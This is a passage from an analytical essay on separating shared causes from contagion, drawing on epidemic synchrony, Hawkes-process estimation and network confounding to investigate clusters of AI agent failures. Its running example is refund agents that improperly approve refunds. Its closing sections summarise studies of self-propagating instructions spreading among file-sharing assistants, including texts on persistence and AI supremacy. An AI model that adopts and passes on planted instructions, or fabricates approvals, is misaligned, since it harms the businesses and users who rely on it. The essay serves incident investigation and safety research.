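The newest studies cover more places but don't settle how much each explanation contributes. Quandelacy, Vincente-González and colleagues compared 22,578 pairs of locations in 14 countries in *Synchronized dynamics of dengue across the Americas* (2025). Large epidemics in different places were six months apart on average, even at distances of up to 10,000 km. Major outbreaks tended to come about five months after an El Niño, according to Scientific American's *Heat and Rain Can Help Predict When Dengue Will Surge*. Quandelacy and colleagues conclude that the synchrony probably reflects both climate and human movement.

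Gabrick, Batista and colleagues make a stronger case for climate in *Climate and dengue synchronization in southern Brazil* (2026). They studied 74 municipalities in the state of Paraná from 2010 to 2024. For each week, they measured the share of municipalities that had an outbreak peak within two weeks before or after it. This share was higher when more days had temperatures and rainfall suitable for dengue. Synchrony was also stronger when the climate was favourable in two other Brazilian states, but the role of climate in starting the synchrony differed between regions.

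However, their models included climate variables but no measure of travel. The share of municipalities with a peak can also rise because dengue has reached more of them. Dengue did expand across Paraná after 2020, and people or mosquitoes must have carried the virus to the new places. Warmer weather may then have allowed it to take hold there, as in the mixed case of the refund agents. A model with only climate variables would attribute both the virus's arrival and its establishment to climate.

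Genetic evidence shows that the dengue virus travels between countries. Rivero, Tique-Salleg and colleagues (2026) used more than 11,000 dengue genomes to reconstruct its movements in the Americas and identified Colombia as a hub, with the virus moving both into and out of the country. Some variants arrived there repeatedly and then spread locally. This is far stronger evidence of transmission than any correlation between case counts could be. But a virus can arrive months before the weather allows an epidemic, so the date of an epidemic may still depend mostly on climate.

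### Cities, states and countries

Whether commuting or distance better explains spread can depend on the size of the places compared. Commuting explained it better in the study of US states, but distance did in the study of cities. The two studies also used different years and kinds of data, so Charu and colleagues tested whether scale itself mattered by applying the earlier method to their own data, first by city and then combined by state. The effects of commuting and population were stronger with states, while distance mattered most with cities.

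Combining places can also hide an effect. In *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Dengue Epidemics, Southern Vietnam*, nearby districts had more similar epidemic timing than distant ones, out to 52 km (p = 0.005). With the same data grouped into provinces, the effect was undetectable (p = 0.38). A province may be too large to show a pattern that fades within 52 km.

Finer data don't always support the travel explanation, however. In Brazil, Churakov and colleagues found that the gravity model explained less as they divided the country into smaller regions, and that rainfall best predicted yearly timing at the finer levels. They suspect that gravity formulas miss local journeys because the formulas assume that people travel mainly to big cities. If so, the weaker result for travel at small scales is partly due to the formula.

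Larger areas bring in causes that are absent from smaller ones. When Morris and colleagues added Sweden and Denmark to their data, population was no longer clearly associated with synchrony. Whether two counties were in the same country was the only factor that remained significant after controlling for the others. Swedish epidemics came up to three weeks later than those in Norway and Denmark. School terms, travel patterns and the promptness of reporting all differ between countries, and the study couldn't separate their effects.

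For AI incidents, the equivalent choice is between agents, deployments and companies. Running the analysis at more than one level is worthwhile where the records allow it, and an estimate of coupling means little unless the investigator says which level it describes.

### Signs of travel and signs of climate

Ordered delays were one of the main signs that travellers spread influenza. In six of the eight seasons that Charu and colleagues studied, epidemics started at more similar times in cities near each other. In several seasons, start dates got later with distance from a starting point in the southern United States. But staggered shared causes can also produce an ordered wave. In autumn 2009, pandemic influenza spread outward from the Southeast, where schools had reopened earliest. Earlier research had found that school openings helped shape that wave, so not all of its order should be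 credited to travellers.

Maps can make influenza's spread look more orderly than it was. *The Geographic Synchrony of Seasonal Influenza* points out that mapmakers often fill in the gaps between sparse reports, and that this may be why some maps show influenza spreading smoothly from a single point.

Long jumps are harder to explain by a season that moves gradually across a country. Charu and colleagues identified one to five jumps per season in which influenza took off far from any infected city. After about 55% of these jumps, influenza activity increased in the surrounding area within two weeks. We would expect a distant outbreak followed by others near it if a traveller had brought the infection. The equivalent in AI would be a failure that appears at one client of a new contractor and then at that contractor's other clients, with no update to explain it.

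The *hierarchy* of city sizes, in which cases rise and fall together more closely in big places than in small ones, also favoured travel, since more people move between big places. But random variation in case counts can produce a similar pattern. Suppose nobody travels, and a shared season makes expected weekly cases rise and fall together everywhere, with a standard deviation of half the average. If the actual counts vary randomly around these expected values (a Poisson distribution), two towns averaging 4 cases a week will have a correlation of 0.5, and two cities averaging 100 will have a correlation of about 0.96. The cities' correlation is higher only because their counts are less noisy relative to their average. Two large retailers could look connected for the same reason, so the null model should include realistic noise at each size.

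Norway also makes the hierarchy harder to interpret. Morris and colleagues divided the United States into 84 overlapping strips of roughly Norway's size and shape. They expected the strips to be more synchronous than Norway because they had on average nine times as many people, but all 84 were less synchronous. The researchers suggest Norway's more uniform climate may be the reason, although they couldn't rule out differences in school terms or travel.

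Epidemics that agreed more in timing than in size, as influenza did in Norway and dengue did in southern Vietnam, were the clearest sign of a climate effect. A shared season can start epidemics on similar dates everywhere, while local immunity and chance make some much bigger than others. Synchrony that returned in El Niño years was also evidence of a climate effect. Pascual and colleagues analysed almost 200 records of dengue and malaria and found that global climate affected the differences between years, while local climate affected the seasonal pattern.

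Uniform timing can also come from gaps in the records. Norway normally collected no influenza reports between weeks 21 and 39. To test the effect of this gap, Morris and colleagues deleted the same weeks from US data that covered the whole year, which increased agreement in timing and reduced agreement in size. Norway's timing therefore looked uniform partly because of when reports were collected. Repeated introductions from abroad could also have started epidemics in many places at about the same time. If the six retailers had kept logs only for the fortnight after the update, their failures would also have looked uniform in timing, whatever the cause.

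## Estimating spread from a short list of dated events

The influenza and dengue studies had years of counts from dozens of places. Someone investigating AI incidents may have 40 dated failures from several months, so most weekly counts will be zero or one. The weekly regression described earlier can estimate little from such sparse counts, and it ignores the order of failures within a week. A *Hawkes process*, which the statistician Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971, uses the dates themselves.

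### How the process works

In a Hawkes process, the rate of events at any moment is a background rate plus a contribution from each past event, which fades with time. In the most common version,

rate at time t = μ + sum over past events of (R/τ) × e^(−(t − tᵢ)/τ)

Here μ is the background rate, tᵢ is the date of a past event, and τ is the memory time, which sets how quickly that event's contribution fades. With R = 0.5 and τ = 2 days, each failure immediately adds 0.25 failures per day to the rate, and two days later it still adds about 0.09.

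The area under one event's contribution is (R/τ) × τ = R. This is the expected number of further events that the event triggers directly, so R is the reproduction number. Researchers who study event data call it the branching ratio.

Background events are the seeds. Each seed triggers R events on average, those trigger R² more, and so on. If R is below one, the expected total, including the seed, is

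1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

If seeds arrive at a rate of μ, all events together arrive at an average rate of μ/(1 − R). A fraction R of all events is therefore triggered by other events, and the rest are seeds. With R = 0.5, each seed produces an average of two events, counting itself, and half of all events are triggered. With R = 0.8, the average is five, and four-fifths of all events are triggered.

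The triggered share equals R only if R and the background are steady. R can exceed one for a while, as it does early in an epidemic, but the triggered share can never exceed one. Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, simulated records in which R temporarily rose from 0.65 to 1.35. In a typical record, 92% of events were triggered, so anyone using that share as an estimate of R would have wrongly concluded that R never reached one.

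The model also gives each event a probability of being a seed. Suppose the background rate is 0.1 failures a day and the only earlier failure, yesterday's, now adds 0.15 a day. A failure today then has a 0.1/0.25 = 40% chance of being a seed. Adding up these probabilities over the list gives the expected number of seeds, which is what the refund investigator wants to know.

If the list pools several deployments, R includes repeated failures at the same deployment as well as spread between deployments. It is better to use only each deployment's first failure, or to give the two kinds of triggering separate terms. *Detecting Mutual Excitations in Non-Stationary Hawkes Processes* (2026) provides an algorithm with mathematical guarantees for finding links between places whose background rates change.

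### How a model update can look like spread

Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, give a quick way to estimate R. The investigator counts the events in equal windows of time, much longer than the memory time, and calculates

R ≈ 1 − √(mean/variance)

When independent events arrive at a steady rate, the variance of the counts equals their mean, so the estimate of spread is zero. When events trigger other events, they bunch together and the variance rises, but any change in the background rate also raises it.

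Suppose failures occur independently at 0.4 a day for 50 days, and then a model update raises the rate to 1.6 a day for another 50 days. Failures do not spread between deployments, so the true R is zero. Ten-day counts average 4 before the update and 16 after it, and the overall mean is 10.

The variance has two parts. Chance contributes 4 before the update and 16 after it, which averages 10. The jump contributes 36, because each period's average is 6 away from the overall mean. The total variance is 46, or 4.6 times the mean, so

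R ≈ 1 − 1/√4.6 ≈ 0.53

We would expect 100 failures in this record, none of them caused by spread, but an investigator who assumed a constant background rate would attribute about 53 of them to spread.

Changing the window doesn't solve the problem. The same calculation gives 0.40 with five-day windows and 0.68 with 25-day windows. If the bunching came from triggering with a short memory, the estimate would level off as the windows got longer. A steady rise is therefore a warning sign, although triggering with a very long memory would also produce one.

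Researchers have argued over this ambiguity in financial markets. In *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013) estimated that R was close to one throughout 1998–2011 for price changes in futures on the S&P 500, a US share index. An R that high would mean that earlier price changes triggered almost all later ones.

Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, showed that changes in the background rate alone could produce such a result. They counted the real price changes on each trading day, then simulated independent events at that day's average rate. They joined the simulated days into two-month records and fitted a Hawkes process with a constant background. The estimated branching ratio stayed near one for almost the whole period from 1998 to 2012, although the true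 value was zero. Leaving out unusually short trading days reduced the estimate, but it stayed above 0.8.

The usual check of the model's fit didn't reveal the mistake. This check stretches and shrinks time according to the fitted rate. If the model is right, the events should then look independent and occur at a steady average rate. Filimonov and Sornette's simulated events passed this check, so a good fit is not evidence of triggering.

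Their simulation means that the estimate would have been near one whether or not price changes triggered each other. It doesn't prove that R was low in the real market. Hardiman and Bouchaud acknowledge that their own conclusion holds only if a Hawkes process describes markets exactly, and that with long windows they attribute slow changes in activity to triggering.

### Letting the background vary

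The obvious remedy is to let the background rate change over time. *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (Omi, Hirata and Aihara, 2017) does this for 122 days of trading in futures on Japan's Nikkei share index. Estimates of R were on average twice as high with a constant background as with a varying one. Around one central-bank announcement, the background changed so much within 20 minutes that treating it as constant gave an estimate of 0.93, compared with 0.46 when it was allowed to vary.

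But a background flexible enough to follow every burst will also absorb real spread. Sornette measured this effect with two sets of 200 simulated records. In one set, R rose from 0.65 to 1.35 for eight memory times. In the other, R stayed at 0.65 while the background rose fivefold for the same period. Sornette then checked whether each method indicated that R had exceeded one.

| Method | Detected a real rise in R | False alarm when only the background rose |
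|---|---|---|
| Only R may jump | 78% | 2.5% |
| R, the background or both may jump | 71% | 0.5% |
| Both vary smoothly, over about 2 memory times | 49% | 9.5% |
| Background varies over about 10 memory times, R over 2 | 94% | 34% |

Letting the background jump reduced false alarms from 2.5% to 0.5% and detection from 78% to 71%, which seems a good tradeoff. The versions with a smoothly changing background did worse because the investigator has to decide in advance how quickly it may change. If it can change quickly, the model attributes spread to the background, and if it can't, the model counts an outside surge as spread.

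The results also depend on the assumed memory time. In a related test where only R could jump, assuming a memory twice as long as the true one raised false alarms from 4% to 34%, because the model then linked independent events to earlier ones. Assuming one half as long cut detection from 79% to 46%. Estimating the memory time from the data kept false alarms at 4%, with 65% detection. Assuming the wrong memory time is a serious concern for AI incidents because their delays vary widely, but logs of when agents opened a file would help measure those delays.

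An AI investigator can instead take the background rate from the null model, which uses documented update dates and rates from unconnected deployments. In the worked example, if the failure rate at those deployments also rose fourfold, the investigator can set the background rate to 0.4 a day and then 1.6, and the estimate of R should fall to about zero. Fixing the background rate this way loses much less statistical power than letting it vary freely.

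### Cyber-attacks and published vulnerabilities

Cyber insurers also need to tell shared causes from spread in attacks on their customers. In *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022), Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues call risks from common vulnerabilities "systematic" and risks from contagion "systemic". For systematic risks, they suggest a *Cox process*, in which the event rate varies randomly with shared factors but events don't trigger each other.

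Both processes can produce runs of busy months, so a correlation between one month's count and the next can't show which process is at work. Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet (2023), in *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation*, report a correlation of 0.91 in one public database of attacks. They give this as a reason to include triggering, while Awiszus and colleagues cite similar correlations as a reason to use a Cox process.

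Boumezoued and colleagues added a list of outside triggers to the Hawkes process:

rate = background + contributions from published software vulnerabilities + contributions from earlier attacks

Publication of a vulnerability can help many attackers at once, so it is analogous to a model update. The researchers first tested the model on a simulated record with a true R of 0.71. The estimate was 0.69 with the outside triggers included, but the standard model, which omits them, gave 1.04 on the same record. An insurer using that figure would have expected each attack to cause more than one other on average, and attacks to multiply without limit. The test used only one simulated record, but we would expect leaving out the triggers to produce an overestimate.

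They then fitted the model to 2,528 real attacks from 2021, using progressively longer lists of vulnerabilities.

| Vulnerabilities included | Number published in 2021 | Estimated R |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.61 |
| Those named in the attack database | 128 | 0.58 |
| US government list of exploited vulnerabilities | 175 | 0.56 |
| US national database, severity above 5 out of 10 | 17,829 | 0.36 |

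In the standard model, about 4.2 of the roughly 7 attacks a day came from earlier attacks. With the longest list, which also gave the best fit, about 2.5 came from earlier attacks, 2.0 from newly published vulnerabilities, and 2.4 from the background.

The drop from 0.56 to 0.36 is hard to interpret, though. The national database adds about 49 vulnerabilities a day, most with no known exploitation, and the model gives each one a tiny effect that fades within a day or so. Together, these effects act much like a background that varies from day to day, and they may partly reflect something else, such as a working week that affects both when vulnerabilities are published and when attacks are recorded. The two shorter lists, whose entries are much more clearly connected to attacks, lowered the estimate only slightly. The remaining 0.36 could also include shared causes that are missing from every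 list.

For AI incidents, the outside triggers might be model releases, outages and the publication of new *jailbreaks* (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). But if a customer of the first retailer posted the refund trick on a forum and customers of the other five copied it, the post was part of the spread. Counting it as an outside trigger would lead the investigator to miss that spread.

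### How many events are enough

A few hundred events are usually enough to estimate R with little bias, if the background is steady and the model is right. *Effective Measure of Endogeneity for the Autoregressive Conditional Duration Point Processes* (2013) reports that the bias is very small for records longer than 200 to 400 events, unless R is close to zero or one. Estimates tend to be too low when R is near one. They tend to be too high when R is near zero because they can't be negative, so we would expect to see small positive estimates fairly often even without any spread.

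Detecting that R is above zero may take fewer events. Suppose the background is constant and there are about 100 failures over ten windows of ten days each. If the failures are independent, the variance of the counts per window will exceed 1.88 times their mean only about 5% of the time. An R of 0.3 gives a variance-to-mean ratio of about 2 on average, so we would detect it only about half the time. An update partway through, or doubt about the memory time, would make detection harder.

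Whether an investigator can show that R rose above one, meaning that failures were multiplying, depends on how far above one it rose. Sornette gives a formula for the number of events needed during the episode to have a 50% chance of detecting the rise. The formula assumes that the investigator knows the memory time and the dates of the episode, and it counts only events whose follow-ups would fall within the record.

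| R during the episode | Events needed |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | About 2,000 |
| 1.35 | About 56 |
| 1.5 | About 30 |

Sornette also applied the method to 135 dated cases from the 2015 outbreak of MERS, a respiratory disease, in South Korea. The model estimated that the first patient infected about 27 people, close to the 26 that contact tracers had found. People who fell ill between 17 and 27 May infected an average of 3.9 others, and later patients only 0.05. Fitting a constant R gave 1.77, which wrongly implies that the outbreak grew throughout.

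This worked with so few cases because the changes were very large and two facts were already known. Earlier research had measured the delay between one case and the next (12.6 days on average), and a single traveller had brought the infection into the country. In the refund cluster, nobody knows the delay, and the number of seeds is what the analysis is trying to find.

Six failures are certainly too few to estimate spread reliably. The six refund agents first failed at intervals of 8, 6, 7, 4 and 4 days, which is more even than independent events usually are. A standard Hawkes process would therefore give an R of about zero, because it assumes a triggered failure is most likely to come immediately after the one that triggered it. But spread could also produce this pattern, for example if a contractor updated one client's file each week by copying from the previous client's. A model with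 a typical delay of about six days might fit the dates very well, and six dates aren't enough to tell which model is right.

An investigator with more events can use simulation to find out whether the record is long enough:

1. Take the background from the null model, with the real session counts and update dates, and draw seeds from it at random.
2. Choose an R, such as 0.3, and a typical delay. Give each seed a random number of follow-ups averaging R, then do the same for the follow-ups until there are no more.
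3. Remove or delay some events, to match what probably happened to the real reports.
4. Fit the model exactly as for the real record, and note the test result.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times for each of several values of R, including zero.

The threshold is the value that only 5% of the runs with R = 0 should exceed. For each other value of R, the *power* is the share of runs that exceed this threshold. If the power is only 30% at R = 0.5, finding no spread in the real record is weak evidence against spread at that level. Textbook thresholds can be too lenient for short records. When Sornette estimated the memory time from the data, a nominal 5% test gave false positives in 6.5–7.6% of simulated records.

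### Missing, late and bunched reports

When reports go missing at random, the estimate of R is too low. Suppose the true R is 0.5, which makes the variance of the counts four times the mean. If only a quarter of failures are reported, the ratio falls to 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.75, and the estimate of R falls to 0.24. Many failures that triggered others are missing from the list, so the failures they triggered look like seeds.

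Uneven reporting can have the opposite effect. If press coverage makes companies four times as likely to report a failure, reports could rise from 0.4 to 1.6 a day without any change in the agents. An estimate that assumes a constant background would then be 0.53 again, for the same reason as in the worked example.

Some methods allow for missing events. *A Multivariate Hawkes Process with Gaps in Observations* (2016) recovered the correct values in simulations even when at least 70% of events were missing. *ABC Learning of Hawkes Processes with Missing or Noisy Event Times* (2020) handles both missing events and inaccurate dates. It simulates records, distorts them in the way the real one was probably distorted, and searches for the values of R and the background that best reproduce the real record. Both methods require a reasonable idea of what is missing, for example from the dates that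 each company's logs cover.

Reporting delays matter most when they vary. If every report came exactly ten days late, the gaps between reports would still match the gaps between failures. Uneven delays can put failures in the wrong order, as they did in the refund cluster, so even uncertain onset dates are better than report dates.

Reports that arrive in batches can make independent events look as if they triggered one another. Filimonov and Sornette simulated independent events, about seven a second, and recorded them in batches once a second. When they gave the events in each batch random times within a single millisecond, the estimate of R was about 0.86, although the true value was zero. The same error could occur with an incident database if an editor entered two weeks of incidents in one afternoon and the investigator used the times of entry.

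Analysts can allow for imprecise dates by giving each event a random time within the period when it could have happened, and repeating the analysis with many such sets of times. Sornette did this for the MERS cases, whose onsets were known only to the day. In 100 versions of a simpler model with one change in R, 95% of the estimated dates for that change fell between 22 and 25 May. If the result varies much more than this, the dates aren't precise enough to support it.

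Finally, a short record cuts off chains of failures at both ends. Failures before the first date may have triggered some of the early ones on the list, which then look like seeds. Some follow-ups to the latest failures won't have happened by the time the record ends. With a memory time of two days, only about 39% of the follow-ups to a failure will come within a day, so a failure one day before the record ends will seem to trigger fewer others than it does. The standard fitting method corrects for the missing follow-ups at the end, but correcting the start requires records from before the cluster began.

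## Tracing who copied from whom

Companies in contact with each other tend to be alike, and their similarities can make them fail at similar times. More incident dates would make an estimate of spread more precise, but the estimate could still be wrong. If nobody has recorded the similarities, no amount of data on timing and contact can show how much of the pattern is due to spread. Evidence of what the companies copied from each other can sometimes answer that question.

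### Why connected companies fail together

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, proved that observational data on social networks generally cannot separate contagion from *homophily*, the tendency of similar people to form ties. In their example, Ian jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey's example might have inspired him, or the two might have become friends through a love of roller coasters, and the same taste for thrills might have made each of them jump. Restraining Joey would help to keep Ian off the bridge only if Joey influences Ian.

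Retailers that share staff and forums often choose the same model too. An investigator can record the model and compare only retailers that use the same one, but the habits behind the choice are harder to record. Suppose some retailers are in a hurry to automate, so they hire the cheapest contractor, swap tips on the same forum, and let their agents pay refunds with few checks. Their hurry makes them more likely to be linked to each other and makes their agents more likely to fail.

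```
A is in a hurry  ----->  A fails in week 1
       |                        |
       v                        |
A and B are linked              |  spread?
       ^                        |
       |                        v
B is in a hurry  ----->  B fails in week 2
```

Even if nothing spreads, A's failure is evidence that A is in a hurry. Because A and B are linked, it is also evidence that B is in a hurry and will therefore fail.

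As an invented example, suppose half of all retailers are in a hurry. Their agents have a 20% chance of failing in any week, compared with 2% elsewhere, and 90% of links join two retailers of the same kind. If A did not fail in week 1, a retailer linked to it has about a 10% chance of failing in week 2. If A did fail, the chance is about 17%. An investigator who didn't know which retailers were in a hurry would probably attribute the extra seven points to contact.

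More data of the same kind won't fix this. Shalizi and Thomas show that the problem remains after allowing for each unit's earlier outcomes, adding a third unit, or assuming that all relationships are linear. Matching similar units accounts only for measured traits. In a study that Shalizi and Thomas discuss, Aral and colleagues examined the adoption of an online service among users of an instant-messaging network. They matched users on 46 characteristics, but the effect of any unmeasured trait that influenced both friendship and adoption could still have been mistaken for contagion.

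An association that is stronger in one direction doesn't prove influence. Christakis and Fowler, who argued that obesity spreads between friends, used one-sided friendships to make their case. They reasoned that if Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, similarity should produce an equally strong association in both directions, while influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian. An AI investigator could make the same argument about a retailer that reads another's files but never shares its own. But Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with homophily and no influence, and still found a stronger association in one direction.

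Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, explains how one person can be the most similar match for another without the reverse being true. Pat, an injured runner, befriends Lee because Lee is the only other injured runner Pat knows. But Lee belongs to a support group full of injured runners, and considers only Lou a friend, because Lou has exactly the same injury as Lee.

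Spread can also make an irrelevant trait look like a cause. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network in which people copied each other's choices and a lasting trait had no effect on those choices. The trait still strongly predicted the choices, because people with the same trait were mostly linked to each other. Similarly, if a refund trick starts at a retailer using one vendor's model and spreads among retailers that mostly use that model, the model will have a high failure rate even if it is no more susceptible than its rivals.

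Ogburn also describes the problem of a shared environment. Two students, Cam and Sam, move to a neighbourhood where fast-food restaurants then replace the grocery store and the gym. Cam gains weight quickly, but Sam doesn't until the winter exams. It looks as if Sam picked up the habit from Cam, although the neighbourhood affected them both. An unannounced model update can mislead someone investigating AI incidents in the same way. Giving each group of deployments that share an environment its own baseline is a good remedy if the investigator can identify the groups. A vendor's records may show which customers received an update together, but there is probably no list of companies whose engineers read the same newsletter.

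Connected deployments provide less information than the same number of independent ones, even when every confounder is measured. By Ogburn's formula, 100 deployments whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.05 with each other give about as much information for estimating an average as 17 independent ones.

### Assumptions that would restore an answer

According to Shalizi and Thomas, an investigator can identify influence by measuring either the hidden traits that affect the outcome or those that affect who is linked to whom. The traits behind the links may be easier to measure. If the contractor assigned staff to clients purely by postcode, the investigator would need to allow only for location when studying links through those staff.

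A comparison group can also help. Shalizi and Thomas describe an approach by Elwert and Christakis that uses a third person who is just as similar to the first but couldn't have influenced them. The association between these two measures homophily, and any additional association between the first person and someone who could have influenced them is presumably influence. For the refund agents, the comparison might be retailers that joined the same forum only after the failures. They probably resemble the earlier members but could not have passed anything on through the forum.

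Shalizi and McFowland (2016), in *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations*, found conditions under which an analyst can infer enough about the hidden traits from the links to control for them. They assume that each member of a network has a hidden position, such as membership of a community, and that the chance of a link between any two members depends only on their positions. Any other lasting traits that affect behaviour must be unrelated to position. The analyst estimates the positions from the whole pattern of links and then controls for them. For some kinds of network, the remaining bias shrinks exponentially as the network grows.

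This could work for thousands of deployments, but six retailers have only 15 possible links, far too few to estimate any retailer's position. Shalizi and McFowland also stress that their assumptions concern behaviour, so an investigator has to defend them with knowledge of the case. If the companies allow it, cutting some links at random would avoid most of these assumptions.

### What genomes add

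Epidemiologists can partly avoid the problem by examining the pathogen. Viruses pick up small copying errors as they reproduce and pass them on to their descendants. Suppose doctors in one city collect 20 influenza samples in January. If all 20 share three mutations that are rare elsewhere, a single arrival probably started a local outbreak. If the samples instead fall into ten groups, each most closely related to viruses from a different country, influenza probably arrived about ten times, even though the case counts could be the same in both situations.

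Genomes of H3N2, one of the main types of seasonal influenza, suggest that winter epidemics in temperate countries usually begin with newly arrived viruses. *Virus evolution and transmission in an ever more connected world* reports that these epidemics go through severe genetic bottlenecks, which implies that local chains of infection typically die out between seasons. Most studies place the main source in east or southeast Asia, but *Global Migration Dynamics Underlie Evolution and Persistence of Human Influenza A (H3N2)* (Bedford, Cobey and colleagues, 2010) found that some strains survived outside Asia for several seasons by moving between northern and southern regions.

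Lemey, Rambaut and colleagues (2014), in *Unifying Viral Genetics and Human Transportation Data*, used genomes to test what carries H3N2 around the world. Earlier studies of US deaths had disagreed about whether commuting or air travel mattered more. The researchers gathered virus sequences from 2002 to 2007 and divided the world into 14 regions with dense air links inside them. They then reconstructed the viruses' family tree and estimated how often lineages moved between regions, using a model of the form

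log(rate of movement) = δ₁β₁x₁ + δ₂β₂x₂ + …

Each x is a possible explanation, such as distance or the number of air passengers, and β is the size of its effect. Each δ is 1 if the model includes that explanation and 0 if it doesn't. The data determine the probability that each δ equals 1.

For air passengers, this probability was above 0.93. Lineages moved about 15 times as often along the busiest connections as along the quietest, after controlling for the other explanations. Distance, seasonality and the synchrony of epidemics had no noticeable support. With 26 smaller regions, air travel remained important and distance gained some support (a probability of 0.76). Uneven sampling across places could have biased the air-travel result, but it held when the researchers used smaller, more balanced sets of samples.

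Regions whose epidemics rose and fell together had not noticeably exchanged more viruses, which is a useful caution against inferring spread from synchrony. The lack of support for seasonality, like the humidity result for US cities, concerns where influenza went, not when epidemics began.

Unlike influenza viruses, which all descend from earlier ones, AI failures can arise independently. Repeated introductions of influenza are still transmission from somewhere, but a refund agent can invent an approval without copying anyone. An investigator therefore has to show that AI failures are related before drawing a family tree of them.

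### Copied mistakes and successive edits

Arbitrary details are the closest thing to mutations in text. Many writers would independently tell an agent to "check the refund limit", but few would make the same spelling mistake or choose the same odd number. Suppose the investigator collects the instruction files that the six refund agents were using when they first failed:

| Retailer | First failure (days from update) | Misspells "received" and has a 40-minute rule | Names a warehouse that only D owns |
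|---|---|---|---|
| A | −23 | Yes | No |
| D | −15 | Yes | Yes |
| B | −9 | Yes | Yes |
| F | −2 | Yes | No |
| C | 2 | No | No |
| E | 6 | No | No |

B's file almost certainly came from D's, since B had no reason to mention D's warehouse. The files at A, D and F are also related, but A's need not be the original. The contractor may have written the mistake into a template and sent it to each of them separately, in which case all three are seeds. If D and F got the text from A, only A is a seed. Including C and E, there are three to five seeds. The number could be lower if someone at C or E heard about the trick and described it in their own words.

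Successive edits can show the order of copying. If one file contains another's changes plus one more, it is probably the later file, although the other could be a later copy from which someone deleted a passage. File histories usually show which happened. Identical files are strong evidence of copying but don't show the route, because the text could have passed between companies in any order.

Logs of what each agent read and wrote can fill this gap. METR also traced messages when it examined OpenAI's agents. If B's agent failed before it first opened D's file, the file did not cause B's first failure. An earlier read makes copying possible but doesn't prove it, since an agent may ignore what it reads.

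### How often would the model write it anyway?

Identical wording is weak evidence of copying when both agents use the same model. Ask one model to explain a refund a thousand times and it may use the same stock phrase in hundreds of the answers. The investigator needs to know how often this happens, and can find out by sampling the model in isolation:

1. Use the same model version, settings and standing instructions as the deployments, but with an empty memory and no access to the suspect files, the forum or other agents.
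2. Give it the same kinds of task, including realistic messages from users.
3. Run it hundreds or thousands of times and count how often the wording appears.
4. Compare that rate with how often genuine copies keep the wording.

Suppose copies keep a phrase 70% of the time. If the isolated model writes the phrase in 30% of runs, finding it at a second retailer is only 2.3 times as likely under copying as under independent failure. An investigator who started with a 20% estimate of the chance of copying should raise it to about 37%. If the phrase is instead a misspelling that never appears in 1,000 isolated runs, its true rate is probably below 0.3%. Finding it at a second retailer is then at least 230 times as likely under copying, and the investigator's estimate should rise from 20% to about 98%.

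The investigator should choose which phrases to look for before comparing the files, or correct for the number of phrases compared, because two long logs from the same model will always share some unusual wording. The investigator also shouldn't count every shared word as separate evidence, because a model's verbal habits tend to appear together.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports such a bundle in texts developed for agents to adopt and pass on. The subjects ranged from whale conservation to AI supremacy, but similar themes kept emerging, including consciousness, persistence and science-fiction role-play, as did words such as "resonance", "mirrors" and "echoes". An investigator who found two of these texts at different companies could easily conclude that one was a copy of the other. Samples from isolated models would show how often the words appear together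 without copying, and therefore how strongly the whole bundle suggests copying.

Published text can also get into a model's training data. If users post a distinctive phrase in 2025, a model trained in 2026 may write it unprompted. The phrase originally spread by copying, but the new model is a shared cause of its appearance in many deployments. Sampling an older model, trained before the phrase was published, can help distinguish copying from a shared cause.

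### Transmission trees among agents that share files

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) provides unusually complete records of an unwanted behaviour spreading among AI agents. In its largest simulations, 30 people each had an assistant with a private memory. The assistants couldn't message each other, but they read and wrote files that their users exchanged. The researchers planted the behaviour in three files and ran the simulation three times with each of four models. The behaviour eventually reached 60% to 100% of the assistants.

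The researchers used the logs to trace where each affected assistant had picked up the behaviour. They looked at the files it had read before adopting the behaviour and treated as the likely source the most recent one that was either planted or written by an assistant already affected. This method could pick the wrong file if an assistant had read several such files, but 90% of the assistants affected after the start had read no other file known to carry the behaviour. The researchers could check the contents of the chosen file in 24 cases, and it carried the behaviour in 23.

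| Model | R for assistants affected in steps 0–15 | R for steps 16–30 | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 0.94 | Over 1,000 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 0.57 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Across all four models, each assistant affected early passed the behaviour to an average of 1.66 others. This average, the reproduction number, then fell below one as fewer unaffected assistants remained.

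The *dispersion parameter* k measures how unevenly cases cause further cases. If each case causes m further cases on average, the variance is m(1 + m/k), so a small k means a few cases cause most of the spread. Overall, k was 0.79, higher than the estimates of roughly 0.1 to 0.6 for SARS and COVID-19. Of the affected assistants, 53% did not pass the behaviour on, and the top 20% caused 69% of the spread.

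The *generation interval*, the time from one assistant's adoption to the adoptions it caused, had a median of 10 steps. Half the intervals fell between 7 and 16 steps, but some were far longer. One file directly affected 14 assistants over 41 steps, and one chain of transmission stalled for 23 steps before resuming. A Hawkes process with a short memory would probably have counted the late cases as seeds.

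The logs also show that assistants whose files had more readers tended to adopt the behaviour earlier. This was because the schedule gave them earlier and more frequent turns, not because being well connected made them more susceptible. Among assistants with at least five turns, 93% of the well-connected ones and 92% of the others eventually adopted it.

Text was a good but incomplete record of copying. In the main tests, which used smaller groups, 68% of the files written by affected assistants included the instruction to pass the behaviour on, but only 55% included it word for word, so searching for exact wording would miss about a fifth of the copies. In a harder version, assistants that held the text in memory left it out of 32% of their files at the first step and about 65% at the next two. The copies that survived were mostly intact.

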